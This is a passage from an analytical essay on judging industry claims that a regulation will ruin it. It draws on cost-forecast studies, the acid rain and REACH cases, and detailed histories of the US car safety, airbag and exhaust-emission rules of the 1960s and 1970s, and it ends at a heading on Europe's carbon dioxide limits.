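If forecasts are unbiased, *α* should be 0 and *β* should be 1. Simpson found only 18 rules with usable figures for both costs, eight of them Dutch and only one from EPA. He estimated *α* at −0.092 (standard error 0.132) and *β* at 0.948 (standard error 0.084). Both estimates are within one standard error of the unbiased values, so Simpson could not reject the hypothesis that regulators were right on average.

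This is weak evidence that they were right. With so few rules, the 95 percent confidence interval for *β* runs from about 0.77 to 1.13, so the data are also compatible with a sizable bias. Simpson writes in the journal version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), that failing to reject a hypothesis with limited and noisy data is not a strong argument for accepting it. The individual forecasts were also often poor. The ratio of predicted to actual cost ranged from 0.207 to 11.2, so one rule cost almost five times its forecast and another cost less than a tenth of its forecast.

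Simpson left industry's estimates out of the test. Whether skewed costs could explain why all twelve estimates in Hodges's study were too high depends on how often very expensive rules occur, which a sample of twelve can't reveal. If an unbiased forecast is too high 60 percent of the time, the chance of twelve overestimates in a row is about 1 in 500. If it is too high 90 percent of the time, as in the example of the ten rules, the chance is 28 percent. Industry's motive to exaggerate is a better reason to suspect its estimates than the count is.

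Skewed costs also make it risky to dismiss a warning of ruin just because most rules turn out cheaper than expected. A rule that destroys an industry would be one of the rare expensive ones, like the rule that cost $280 million.

### Sulfur dioxide

The most famous overestimate concerns acid rain. In 1990 Congress required power plants to emit less sulfur dioxide, and from 1995 they had to hold a tradable permit for every ton they emitted. A power company will not normally pay more for a permit than it would spend to avoid emitting a ton, so the permit price is a rough guide to the cost of the last ton removed.

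Early industry estimates of the cost of cutting sulfur dioxide emissions went as high as $1,500 a ton, and Goodstein and Hodges give EPA's prediction as $750. Permits sold for $100 or less in 1997 and for about $150, a tenth of the highest industry estimate, in early 1999.

Harrington and colleagues describe several unexpected causes of the difference. Analysts had assumed that scrubbers would remove 80 to 85 percent of the sulfur from a plant's exhaust gases, but they typically removed about 95 percent. Older boilers could burn a mixture with up to 40 percent low-sulfur coal, while analysts had allowed for 5 percent. Railroad deregulation had also made low-sulfur coal from the West cheaper to transport. This and other developments unrelated to the rule would have cut emissions by about two million tons anyway, so part of the error was in the baseline forecast of emissions without the rule.

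The tenfold difference still exaggerates how wrong industry was. The initial supply of permits was larger than expected, which pushed the price down. Goodstein and Hodges put actual compliance costs at between a quarter and an eighth of industry's estimates. The price of a permit is also a poor measure of what companies have already spent. A company that has paid for a scrubber can remove additional tons cheaply, so permits may be cheap even after companies have spent heavily on construction. That is roughly what happened in the program's first phase, when companies built many scrubbers. Harrington and colleagues judge that the forecast of total cost was accurate for that phase and too high only for the second.

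### The EU's chemicals law

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, requires companies to register the substances they make or import and to supply safety data about them. In a 2002 study for the Federation of German Industries, the consulting firm Arthur D. Little projected that, in its worst scenario, Germany would lose 2.35 million jobs under the planned law.

The European Commission then reduced the requirements. In October 2003 it put the direct cost to the chemical industry at €2.3 billion over 11 years, compared with €12.6 billion for a draft it had published that May. The lower figure is about €210 million a year, well under a tenth of 1 percent of the industry's sales. The law took effect in 2007, and the last main registration deadline passed in 2018 without anything resembling the worst scenario. Because REACH had been softened, this outcome refutes a prediction about the final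 law more clearly than it refutes the 2002 study. But even €12.6 billion over 11 years would have been a small share of sales, which is a reason to doubt that the original plan could have done so much damage.

### Rules that cost more than predicted

Some estimates have been far too low. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, requires public companies to assess their internal financial controls. Many must also have an auditor check the assessment. In 2003 the SEC estimated the cost at $91,000 a year per company, not counting the auditor's fee. In 2005 the association Financial Executives International surveyed 217 companies, which reported an average first-year cost of $4.36 million, including about $1.3 million for the auditor.

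The comparison is not quite fair, because the companies in the survey were large and many of their managers disliked the rule. The companies' average revenue was $5 billion, so even this cost was less than a tenth of 1 percent of it. A large fixed cost was a greater threat to small companies, but regulators repeatedly postponed the auditor requirement for them, and Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. The outcome for large companies therefore can't show whether the full rule would have driven small ones off the stock market.

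EPA also underestimated the cost of the 2010 renewable fuel standard, the rule whose opponents told regulators about many more harms than they told their investors. Fuel companies use credits to show that they have met the standard, and the price of a credit is an upper limit on what the rule adds to the cost of fuel. In 2013 credit prices exceeded EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400 percent, partly because advanced biofuels were slow to become available. Prices fell after EPA announced that it would require less biofuel. The oil companies' complaints about cost therefore had some substance.

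Goodstein and Hodges found only overestimates of the cost of rules that prevent pollution, but they found that the cost of cleaning it up was underestimated. In 1972, EPA expected the country to need $12.6 billion for sewage treatment systems, but actual spending exceeded $160 billion by 1981.

Compliance cost can also leave out part of the harm. Harrington and colleagues list disrupted production, discouraged investment and slower innovation among the effects that agencies' cost estimates normally omit. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argues that agencies tend to understate costs and inflate benefits. Most of its evidence concerns benefits, but it also reports that the US Department of Energy expected air conditioner shipments to fall by 2.1 percent when an efficiency standard took effect, and they fell by 26.1 percent. Part of that drop probably came from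 customers rushing to buy the cheaper models the year before.

### Closures and layoffs

Data on closures and job losses come closer to testing a claim of ruin than cost data do. In 1990 the economist Robert Hahn and a co-author predicted for the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, that proposed amendments to the Clean Air Act would eliminate at least 20,000 jobs, a figure they called a "rock-bottom estimate". They expected most of the losses to come from closing coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for blast furnaces.

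Congress passed amendments that were in most respects stricter on toxic air pollution than the bill Hahn had studied, and it funded retraining for workers who lost their jobs because of them. Goodstein and Hodges report that fewer than 7,000 workers received this help in almost seven years. None came from a closed coke plant, and most were miners of high-sulfur coal in the East who lost their jobs because of the acid rain rules, while low-sulfur mining boomed in the West. The prediction was wrong about coke ovens, but the law did shrink eastern high-sulfur coal mining, which the estimate of 20,000 had left out.

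These figures probably understate the losses, since some workers who lost their jobs may never have applied for help. Harrington and colleagues also mention preliminary signs that EPA's 1993 coke oven rule contributed to rising coke imports, which may have harmed the US coke industry.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics used to ask companies the main reason for their large layoffs. In 2010 they attributed about 0.3 percent of the lost jobs to government regulation or intervention, and about 25 percent to a fall in demand. Companies that dislike regulation had no obvious reason to leave it out of their answers. But when a rule raises prices and so reduces demand, companies may attribute the layoffs to demand instead of the rule. The survey also missed small layoffs and factories that were never built.

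The national percentage can also stay low when a small industry disappears. If a rule closed every plant in an industry with 2,000 workers, the loss would hardly show in a country where large layoffs affect more than a million people in a bad year. The statistics are good evidence against the claim that regulation in general is destroying jobs on a huge scale, but much weaker evidence against one industry's claim about one rule.

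### Why a list of false alarms gives no rate

The Cry Wolf Project's collection of failed industry warnings has a counterpart on chemicals, also titled *Cry Wolf*, published in 2015 by ChemSec, a Swedish organization that campaigns against hazardous substances. Neither collection can supply a failure rate for industry's predictions, because the compilers chose cases in which the prediction had failed.

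If industries made 55 warnings in a period, a collection of 50 false ones shows that at least 91 percent were false, but if they made 500, it shows only that at least 10 percent were. A longer list of false warnings doesn't show how often warnings are false unless someone also counts the true ones. Combining lists can also count the same cases twice. The Cry Wolf Project's *Behind the Numbers* (1997), for example, is an entry about the article by Goodstein and Hodges, so both cover the same dozen rules.

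Even a complete list of warnings about rules that took effect would be a biased sample because, as Simpson notes, nobody can observe the accuracy of cost estimates for rules that governments never issued. Suppose industries give 100 warnings, of which 10 are correct, and officials recognize eight of the correct ones and withdraw those rules. Two of the remaining 92 rules then destroy an industry. A historian studying those 92 would find that about 2 percent of the warnings came true, although 10 percent of the original 100 were correct. The better officials are at spotting ruinous rules, the more the record understates how often industry was right.

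None of the studies described here drew its sample from predictions that a rule would destroy an industry. Their samples were rules with usable cost data, whether or not anyone had predicted ruin. To estimate how often such predictions are right, a researcher would have to take every rule that an agency proposed over some period and collect the warnings from the public comments before looking at what happened. Each warning would need a date and a definition of the industry. The researcher would then have to separate the rules that applied as proposed from those that the agency softened or withdrew, and compare closures under the first group with an estimate of closures without the rules. Until someone does this, any figure for the share of these warnings that are false is an assumption.

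## Checking a claim that there is too little time: the first US car safety standards

In September 1966 Congress ordered the government to issue the first federal safety standards for cars by January 31, 1967. The new safety agency published 23 proposed standards on December 3, to take effect on September 1, 1967, around the start of the 1968 model year. Within two weeks the heads of Ford and Chrysler warned of plant closures.

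Henry Ford II, Ford's chairman, told reporters that some of the standards would make it impossible to build certain cars. Chrysler's chairman, Lynn Townsend, joined him a day later, according to The Press' *Safety Standards May Close Plants* (1966). Townsend said Chrysler wanted to meet the standards, but that the government had to allow time to design, test and tool cars if production was to continue lawfully "after September 1, 1967". Henry Ford also said, "If we can't meet them when they are published we'll have to close down," according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Quote*.

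### What the carmakers objected to

Most new American cars had come with front lap belts since the 1964 models. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978), a study for the US Department of Transportation, traces the seat belt installation standard to what the industry was already doing. In a later case about airbags, the judges wrote that nobody had objected to that standard, according to the opinion on law.co. That is slightly too strong, because Ford wanted shoulder harnesses to be optional. It argued that many customers would not use them and should not have to pay for them. This objection was much milder than the one in the popular version of the story, in which the carmakers said that seat belts would destroy them.

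Ford's general comments to the agency in January 1967, which Bunch and Kubacki reprint, are much more specific than its chairman's remarks. Ford broadly accepted the aim of each standard, but said that none of its 1968 lines would meet all of the standards as written and that it could not change every line in time.

Some of Ford's objections were about time, and others were about whether a standard was worth meeting. Ford said that its 1968 cars could not meet the proposed strength for seat anchorages, and that stronger anchorages would not make anyone safer. The agency wanted steering columns to move no more than three inches toward the driver in a 30-mile-an-hour crash, while Ford thought a five-inch limit might be safer. The mirror standard would have made mirrors stick out eight inches or more on most Ford cars, which Ford considered a danger to cyclists.

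The clearest threat concerned the Bronco, a four-wheel-drive vehicle that Ford had developed from a truck. Ford said that if the agency treated it as a passenger car, the only practical decision would be to stop making it. Even a rushed redesign for 1969, Ford argued, would meet only some of the standards and would waste tooling that the company had not yet paid off. This prediction was more specific than "we'll have to close down", because Ford named the product and the part of the rule that would end it.

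### How much time there was

Ford explained that it had three or four months, not the seven that most people counted between the January deadline for issuing the standards and September 1. Before making cars for sale, it had to build trial cars using parts made with the final production tools, and it needed those parts between April 10 and May 8. Counting from January 31, that left ten to fourteen weeks to redesign a part, make the tools and produce samples.

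This is good evidence, and an official can check it against tooling orders for earlier models. Ford also attached a detailed account of its development schedule, although it said it would rather not have shown this to competitors. A company that only wanted to protest would have had less reason to disclose it.

But some of the work had been done before December. The government already had safety standards for the cars it bought, and the Act required the first general standards to follow existing ones as far as possible. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which had taken over the agency's work, noted in a 1972 letter that officials had asked for suggestions as early as October 8, 1966. All General Motors cars and some Chryslers already had steering columns that absorbed the force of a crash. Even Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine that attacked the proposals as unrealistic,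 quoted a manufacturer that had begun preparing "long before the present safety law was enacted".

Carmakers therefore did have too little time to meet the provisions that went beyond existing practice, such as those on seat anchorages, but lack of time was a poor objection to the rest.

### What the government changed

The agency issued the final rule on January 31, 1967. The table compares parts of the proposal in the Federal Register (1966) with the rule in the Federal Register (1967).

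| Subject | Proposal, December 1966 | Rule, January 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Main effective date | September 1, 1967 | January 1, 1968 |
| Vehicles like the Bronco | No separate class | New class, exempt from many passenger car standards |
| Head restraints | Required | Left out |
| Tires and rims | Two standards | Left out |
| Lights and reflectors | Ordinary cars included | Only vehicles at least 80 inches wide |
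| Movement of steering column | Up to 3 inches | Up to 5 inches |
| Reach of controls | Tested for a small woman wearing a belt | Tested for "a person" wearing a belt |

The agency kept the requirement for shoulder harnesses in the front outer seats of most cars. It restored most of what it had left out within two years, so those items were only delayed. The carmakers also sued over a standard for interior padding that they considered impossible to meet. The agency withdrew it and wrote a new one with the carmakers' help.

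Time magazine reported that the manufacturers greeted the rule with public silence and "a private sense of relief". The predicted closures did not happen, and in October 1967 a news agency report, *Bid By U.S. To Cut Road Toll* (Papers Past), said most of the standards were going into the 1968 cars.

Because the rule was softened, the outcome can't show whether the original proposal would have forced Ford to stop some production lines on September 1. Ford may well have been right about that. But four more months, a new class of vehicle and some looser or later requirements were enough to remove the danger. If safety standards had been about to destroy the industry, it would have needed much larger concessions.

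A plant that missed the September date could not have lawfully sold its cars and would have stood idle until the new tools arrived, whereas "close down" suggests a permanent closure. Ford said in its comments that shutting down a vehicle line could bankrupt a small manufacturer but would "cripple" a larger one. Such a stoppage would be very serious for workers and suppliers, but a later date would prevent it.

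### Sales, costs and lives

American factories sold about 8.8 million cars in 1968, the first year under the standards, up from 7.4 million in 1967. Part of the increase was due to a strike that stopped work at Ford for 57 days, according to the Czech magazine Automobil Revue, and pushed some 1967 sales into 1968. But 1968 sales were also slightly higher than the 8.6 million of 1966, before either the strike or the standards. Sales did not collapse, although we can't tell from these totals how many cars the industry would have sold without the standards.

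Bunch and Kubacki examined three standards in detail, including the one for steering columns, and found little effect on how fully carmakers used their plants. They reported that the industry considered 30 of the 46 standards issued by then good or acceptable, and only two nuisances. The standards the industry liked included those on seat anchorages and steering column movement, both of which Ford had attacked. However, these ratings came from one consultant, who had just retired from following safety standards for the manufacturers' association. The ratings were also of the final standards, and the one on steering columns had been changed to the figure Ford preferred.

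GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found 15 to 25 percent fewer deaths and serious injuries in cars of the 1966 to 1968 model years, and 25 to 30 percent fewer in 1969 and 1970 models. The 1966 and 1967 models came out before the federal standards applied, so the standards can't have caused all of the first reduction.

The same problem affects the best-known estimate of lives saved. NHTSA's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015) estimates that safety equipment saved about 613,000 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. The total includes lives saved by equipment that carmakers fitted before any standard required it, so it is higher than the number saved by the standards.

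NHTSA estimated in 2004 that all its standards together added about $840, in 2002 dollars, to the cost of the average 2001 car, or roughly 4 percent of its price.

### Airbags

The fight over airbags shows what can happen when carmakers do get more time. In 1970 the government required cars built from July 1973 to protect people in the front seats automatically, which at the time meant airbags. On April 27, 1971, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, by then Ford's president, went to the White House to ask President Nixon for relief from safety rules.

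Nixon secretly taped the conversation. The Cry Wolf Project's *National Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 Quotes* quotes Iacocca telling him that "safety has really killed all of our business" and that shoulder harnesses and head rests were "complete wastes of money". Sales had been poor in 1970, at about 6.5 million cars, but there had also been a recession and a long strike at General Motors. In 1973 American factories sold a record 9.7 million cars, while the harnesses and head rests were still compulsory.

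Later in 1971 the Department of Transportation proposed to postpone the airbag requirement to August 1975. Albaum (2005), in *Safety Sells*, a history of airbag regulation, attributes the delay to presidential intervention. Albaum, a former officer of an insurance company that campaigned for airbags, does not claim to be neutral. In the meantime carmakers could install an interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Ford had promoted the device, but drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred the government from requiring it.

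More postponements followed. A new rule in 1977 set deadlines in the early 1980s, but the Reagan administration repealed it in 1981 before it took effect. In 1983, in a case brought by the insurer State Farm, the Supreme Court ruled that the repeal was unlawful because NHTSA had not properly justified it. Justice White wrote that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost", and that NHTSA had not even considered requiring airbags alone.

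NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984) finally required automatic protection in all new cars from the 1990 model year, after a phase-in that began with 10 percent of 1987 models. Carmakers could use either airbags or automatic belts. Customers preferred airbags, and by 1990 Chrysler, now under Iacocca, was installing driver's-side airbags in every car it built in the United States. Congress required airbags in a 1991 law that took full effect later that decade.

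Sixteen years passed between the first deadline and the one that took effect. A shortage of engineering time can't explain opposition for that long, especially as General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s. The carmakers also objected to the cost and questioned whether airbags worked well enough, and those objections needed separate evidence. Some of the doubts about safety were reasonable, and testing mattered. Despite the years of postponement, airbags killed some children and small adults once they became common, and NHTSA had to revise its requirements.

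### Questions about the next deadline

An assessor can start by asking when a firm must freeze its design and when it must order tools. The relevant time runs from the final text of the rule to those dates, and it may be less than half of the official period, as it was for Ford. The assessor can also ask when the firm first knew roughly what the rule would require, and what it has done since.

The next question is which provisions need new tools, and for which products. Ford had nine basic lines of cars and redesigned them in different years because it did not have enough engineers or tools for all of them at once. A rule that applied to each line at its next redesign would have cost less than one with a single deadline, though some buyers would have waited years for safer cars. If only a few provisions need new tools, the government can delay those and keep the original deadline for the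 rest.

Another check is to ask what the firm would do if the deadline stayed the same. In April 1971 the government adopted a bumper standard that took effect in September 1972. Carmakers complained that this was too soon, and Bunch and Kubacki judge that they were right. The carmakers had to attach ready-made shock absorbers instead of redesigning the body, which made cars longer, uglier and about 100 pounds heavier. Iacocca put the price increase at more than $100 by 1975. The deadline did real harm, but the carmakers met it and went on selling cars, which shows that a deadline can be too short without being fatal to the firms that have to meet it.

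Exempting some firms from a standard may hurt their competitors. NHTSA later proposed delaying one of the bumper requirements for large cars to help Chrysler, which was in financial trouble. American Motors, a smaller company, complained that this put it at a disadvantage. Before granting an exemption, an official should find out which firms have already paid to comply and would lose sales to those that have not.

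Finally, a firm that asks for two more years should be able to say what it will have finished after one. It could promise a working prototype or signed orders for tools, and the government could grant the second year only if the firm keeps that promise. A firm that really needs the time loses little by agreeing. If it reaches the new deadline with nothing ordered and asks for another extension, officials have good reason to think that lack of time was never its main objection.

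## Checking a claim that the technology does not exist: car exhaust standards

In 1966 the carmakers knew how to build the parts the government wanted but said they lacked the time. Their 1970 claim about exhaust was stronger. They said nobody yet knew how to mass-produce a car as clean as Congress was demanding.

The Clean Air Amendments, which President Nixon signed on December 31, 1970, required 1975 models to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by 90 percent in 1976 models. This was a technology-forcing rule, which sets a standard that no product on sale yet meets so that firms must develop one that does.

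Congress had reasons to try this. In 1967 a cabinet secretary testified that emission control had tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". Judge Leventhal quoted this testimony in his opinion in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the main court case about the limits. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement.

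### What Ford and General Motors said

Iacocca's warning that the bill could stop car production is best known in a shortened form. The version in a Cry Wolf Project entry presents the whole bill as the threat. In the longer text that Autocar reprints, Ford said that "some of the changes in this bill" could stop production after January 1, 1975, so a legislator could ask which ones. Ford also made a prediction that, unlike the famous version, could be proved false. It said it did not think it could meet the limits by 1975, however much it spent and however many people it assigned.

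General Motors (GM) was more careful. In September 1970 its president, E. N. Cole, wrote to Senator Edmund Muskie, the bill's main sponsor, that GM "does not at this time know how" to get production cars down to the bill's limits. The letter is printed in the Congressional Record's *National Air Quality Standards Act of 1970* (1970). Cole did not predict that GM would close. He expected it to meet the weaker limits that the government had already proposed for 1975, which would have cut hydrocarbons by 95 percent and carbon monoxide by 86 percent from the levels of cars with no controls. The bill required cuts of 98 and 97.5 percent, so a car could emit less than a fifth as much carbon monoxide as under the weaker limits.

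GM later gave its most quoted warning, saying that if it had to put catalytic converters on all its 1975 models, it was "conceivable that complete stoppage of the entire production" could occur. Sources disagree about the date. The Cry Wolf Project attributes the words to testimony that GM vice president Ernest Starkman gave to Congress in 1972, but dates its own entry March 17, 1973. Starkman did appear before a Senate subcommittee on March 28, 1972, but his prepared statement, in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Implementation of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970* (1972), contains no such warning. The words fit the hearings that EPA opened on March 12, 1973, where the main dispute was whether to require converters on every car or only on some. GM therefore more likely gave the warning in March 1973, to EPA rather than Congress.

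The date matters because GM knew far more in 1973 than in 1970, when it was talking about technology it did not have. By 1973 it had already tested a device and was talking about the risk of putting it into millions of cars at once.

### EPA refuses a delay

Congress had included what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". Carmakers could ask EPA to suspend the 1975 limits for one year, and EPA could agree only if it found that all four of these conditions held:

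- The suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
- The company had made all good faith efforts to comply.
- The company had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough.
- A study by the National Academy of Sciences, together with other information, had not indicated that technology was available.

Volvo applied in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and GM soon followed. Ford warned that a refusal would shut down much of the industry. GM could show that it had tried to comply. Starkman told the senators that the company had tested 380 experimental cars over 2.4 million miles and examined more than 600 catalysts from 42 suppliers. It planned to spend $225 million on the problem in 1972, about 0.8 percent of its latest annual sales. None of its systems had stayed within the limits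 for the 50,000 miles the law required, and some promising catalysts had lasted less than 5,000 miles.

A catalytic converter sits in the exhaust pipe, where a catalyst such as platinum helps burn the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons that the engine left unburned. The converter needs unleaded gasoline, because lead coats the catalyst and stops it from working.

William Ruckelshaus, the head of EPA, refused all five applications on May 12, 1972. Carmakers and their suppliers had submitted data on 500 test cars. Only one had met the limits, and nobody had driven a car with a full 1975 system for 50,000 miles. EPA therefore predicted what the cars would do, using the formula

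emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor.

The result depends heavily on the deterioration factor. EPA used 0.80 for hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, partly because it assumed that owners would replace the catalyst once. A factor below 1 implies that the exhaust gets cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.40 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.32 at 50,000 miles under EPA's factor, which is within the limit of 0.41, but 1.0 under the Academy's, which is more than twice the limit.

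GM had done little testing of the best type of catalyst, so EPA estimated the emissions of a hypothetical GM car fitted with another company's catalyst. It started with the exhaust of GM cars without converters and calculated how much pollution the catalyst, which had been tested mostly on Fords, would have removed.

### Which mistake would be worse

Four of the companies appealed, and on February 10, 1973, the federal appeals court in Washington told EPA to reconsider. Judge Leventhal accepted that EPA could rely on predictions, and that technology did not have to be finished in 1972 to be "available" for 1975 cars. But the companies had produced the only actual test results, and those showed failure. To override them with a forecast, EPA had to show that its forecasting method was reliable.

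How sure EPA had to be depended on the consequences of a wrong decision. Granting an unnecessary delay would make the air somewhat dirtier. The Academy had estimated that one year's delay would make little difference, since the limits for 1974 models already cut hydrocarbons by 80 percent and carbon monoxide by 69 percent from uncontrolled levels. Refusing a delay that the companies did need could reduce output and jobs. It might also make the air dirtier, because people who disliked the new cars, or could not get one, would keep driving old ones.

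An EPA official, George Allen, had argued the opposite at the 1972 hearings. He said that if EPA refused a delay and the technology failed, the agency could relax the limits later, whereas a delay would be almost impossible to take back. Leventhal replied that relaxing the limits late would punish whichever company had done best. Ford, for example, seemed to be ahead of GM. If Ford equipped its factories to meet the strict limits and EPA then relaxed them to rescue a slower competitor, Ford would be left selling cars that cost more and drove worse.

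The reasoning can be put as a formula, although the court gave no numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the industry can't comply, *R* the harm from a wrong refusal and *G* the harm from a wrong grant. Refusing does less expected harm only if

*p* × *R* < (1 − *p*) × *G*, which means *p* < *G* ÷ (*R* + *G*).

If a wrong refusal would do nine times as much harm as a wrong grant, the regulator should refuse only when it is more than 90 percent sure that the industry can comply. A longer delay increases *G*, the harm from a wrong grant, so an argument that justifies a one-year delay may not justify a five-year one. Leventhal wrote that the opinion did not support further suspensions.

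The carmakers did not persuade the court that the industry might close, but smaller harms were enough for them to win the case. Leventhal called a shutdown a "theoretical possibility". EPA could legally stop sales of cars that failed the standards, but the court was certain the agency would never do so, because about one job in seven depended on car production.

International Harvester also complained that the limits would end production of its light trucks, which needed powerful engines to pull heavy loads. EPA did not dispute this, but answered that other companies could supply enough vehicles. The court held that Congress had meant the 1975 limits for passenger cars, and exempted light trucks from them.

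Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges should assess deterioration factors at all. He would have required EPA to let the companies challenge its method before the agency decided.

### The April 1973 decision

EPA held more than two weeks of new hearings and demanded documents from carmakers and suppliers. Ruckelshaus announced his decision on April 11. The decision, reprinted in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), divides the claim that the technology did not exist into three, each of which needed its own evidence: prototypes could not pass the official tests, factories could not make enough converters, and the converters would fail on the road.

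The evidence from prototypes had improved a good deal in 11 months. Six cars in GM's latest test fleet had completed 50,000 miles, and at the end of that distance three met the limits and two almost did. EPA now estimated, with 95 percent confidence, that GM could meet the limits with at least 93 percent of its sales and Ford with at least 55 percent. The figure was 26 percent for American Motors and for International Harvester, and zero for Chrysler. For the whole industry it was 66 percent, which Ruckelshaus judged too low to satisfy demand.

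The companies therefore disagreed about whether the technology existed. Chrysler was the most pessimistic about converters, and it had spent about a third as much on emission control per dollar of sales as Ford and GM. Ruckelshaus was "seriously troubled" by this, though he noted that American Motors had also spent little and that smaller companies might be less able to pay for research. A firm's research budget is worth checking when the firm says that something can't be done.

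The companies' claims about failures on the road depended on what they counted as a failure. They reported that 10 to 20 percent of converters had failed in tests, and Chrysler mentioned rates of up to 40 percent, but they often counted any physical damage. One badly melted Chrysler catalyst still removed 70 percent of the hydrocarbons and 90 percent of the carbon monoxide. Chrysler had also run its catalysts on test cycles designed to overstress parts. In the past, these cycles had broken components about ten times as often as ordinary driving.

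The claim that persuaded Ruckelshaus was about production. The industry would need more than ten million converters in the first year, and nobody had mass-produced them before. To stay on schedule, carmakers were ordering tools before they had finished the design. Ruckelshaus wrote that he might have discounted these worries if the carmakers alone had expressed them, since they had an obvious interest in "painting a dark picture". But Walker Manufacturing, which made converter parts, expressed the same fears in the strongest terms, and the chemical company W. R. Grace agreed less emphatically. Both stood to lose sales if EPA delayed the converters.

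Ruckelshaus considered requiring converters on all 1975 cars, or giving the industry another year by setting limits that cars could meet without them. He chose a phase-in that required converters on a substantial share of cars in 1975 and prepared the industry to use them on the rest in 1976. The table gives the limits in grams per mile.

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
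| Uncontrolled cars | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limits for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original limits for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits for 1975, national | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

Ruckelshaus expected most models to meet the national limits without a converter, but the California limits would require one on every ordinary car. California bought about a tenth of the country's new cars. That was enough cars for every company to learn how to make converters for each of its models, but not so many that a faulty batch would stop the whole industry. A single national limit that required converters on some cars would have mostly affected the companies with the dirtiest engines, and the others might have learned nothing. California also had the worst smog, its own inspectors and a long history of applying new limits first, and Ford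 and GM had proposed starting there.

Catalyst suppliers warned that the phase-in's small production runs would raise the cost of each converter, but Ford and GM each said that this would add no more than $45 to the price of a car. EPA expected emission controls to make a 1975 car with a converter cost about $160 more than a 1973 model.

Time reported that GM's chairman was "dismayed" by the decision, and that the consumer advocate Ralph Nader called it "capitulation" to the industry. Henry Ford II thought that even the national limits might force Ford to put "expensive, untried catalysts" on most of its cars.

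### What happened in 1975

Factories kept running. A March 1975 article in *Science*, reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Clean Air Act* (1975), reported that GM had put converters on 85 percent of its cars and that "it loves them". Engineers had previously cut emissions by detuning engines, which wasted fuel. Once converters cleaned the exhaust, engineers could tune engines for efficiency again, and the fuel saved was worth more than the converter cost.

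EPA had softened the rule, but GM voluntarily did most of what the original rule would have required, in the same model year for which it had said a complete stoppage of production was conceivable. Its experience is therefore unusually good evidence about its warning. GM's fears about production were reasonable in March 1973, and some of its suppliers shared them, but the danger was much smaller than GM had suggested.

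The result is weaker evidence about GM's 1970 claim, because these cars had to meet only the interim limits. It is also hard to tell from the industry's finances in these years whether the standards hurt it. Chrysler lost $73.5 million in the last quarter of 1974, but the country was in a recession and fuel prices had soared.

Some of the lesser warnings had substance. Carmakers had feared that the law would make them recall cars whose emission controls did not work. According to an opinion by Chief Judge Wright, EPA ordered Chrysler in 1978 to recall 1975 cars with two types of engine. Converters also turned some of the sulfur in gasoline into sulfuric acid, which worried EPA for a time, although by 1975 one of its researchers thought people had exaggerated the risk.

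### Honda's engine

Honda had meanwhile met the original 1975 limits without a converter. Its CVCC engine ignited a small amount of rich fuel mixture, which ignited a much leaner mixture in the main part of the cylinder. The extra air reduced carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in the exhaust. Every Honda that EPA tested passed "with ease", according to the Senate Committee on Public Works record. According to Honda's own figures, so did a Chevrolet Vega that the company had converted.

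One working car refutes a claim that no technology exists, but it can't show that a whole industry could adopt the technology by a given date. Ruckelshaus accepted that the engine was probably better than a converter, but found that the other companies would need considerably more than five years to change their production equipment. Ford said a complete changeover would take a decade. There was also little evidence yet on how well the engine would work in large cars, which made up much of Detroit's sales.

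Honda's success weakened one argument for delay. Some people wanted to give the industry time to find something better than converters. Ruckelshaus replied that strict limits would give a better engine an advantage sooner, because its maker could sell cars that competitors could not match.

### When cars met the original limits

By early 1975 the carmakers were asking for a five-year freeze. They said stricter limits would require more expensive catalysts, waste fuel and force them to drop some models. By then, according to the *Science* article in the Congressional Record, research by EPA and the National Academy of Sciences left little doubt that the original limits were technically feasible. EPA granted another year, and Congress postponed the limits again in 1977. According to a Senate fact sheet from that year, also in the Record, all the US carmakers had said they could meet a pending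 bill's final limits by 1980.

The original hydrocarbon limit of 0.41 grams per mile applied to 1980 models, five years late. The carbon monoxide limit of 3.4 grams applied from 1981, although EPA let some models wait up to two years longer. Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams for 1981, and the original limit was phased in only from 1994 models.

Nitrogen oxides were harder to cut because breaking them down requires removing oxygen, while burning carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons requires adding it. A three-way catalyst does both, but only if a sensor keeps the mixture very close to 14.7 parts of air to one part of fuel. A study for the California Air Resources Board found that almost all carmakers adopted three-way converters between 1979 and 1981, at significant cost.

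Ford was therefore right in 1970 to doubt that it could meet the limits by 1975, and Cole was right that GM did not know how. EPA's 1973 estimates support them, since a third of the industry's sales could not be relied on to pass. But Ford and Cole were wrong insofar as they implied that missing the date would end car production, because the law provided for a delay and Congress could grant more. The actual dates don't show how long the work had to take, because the carmakers lobbied for each postponement, and each one gave engineers less reason to hurry.

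### Europe's carbon dioxide limits

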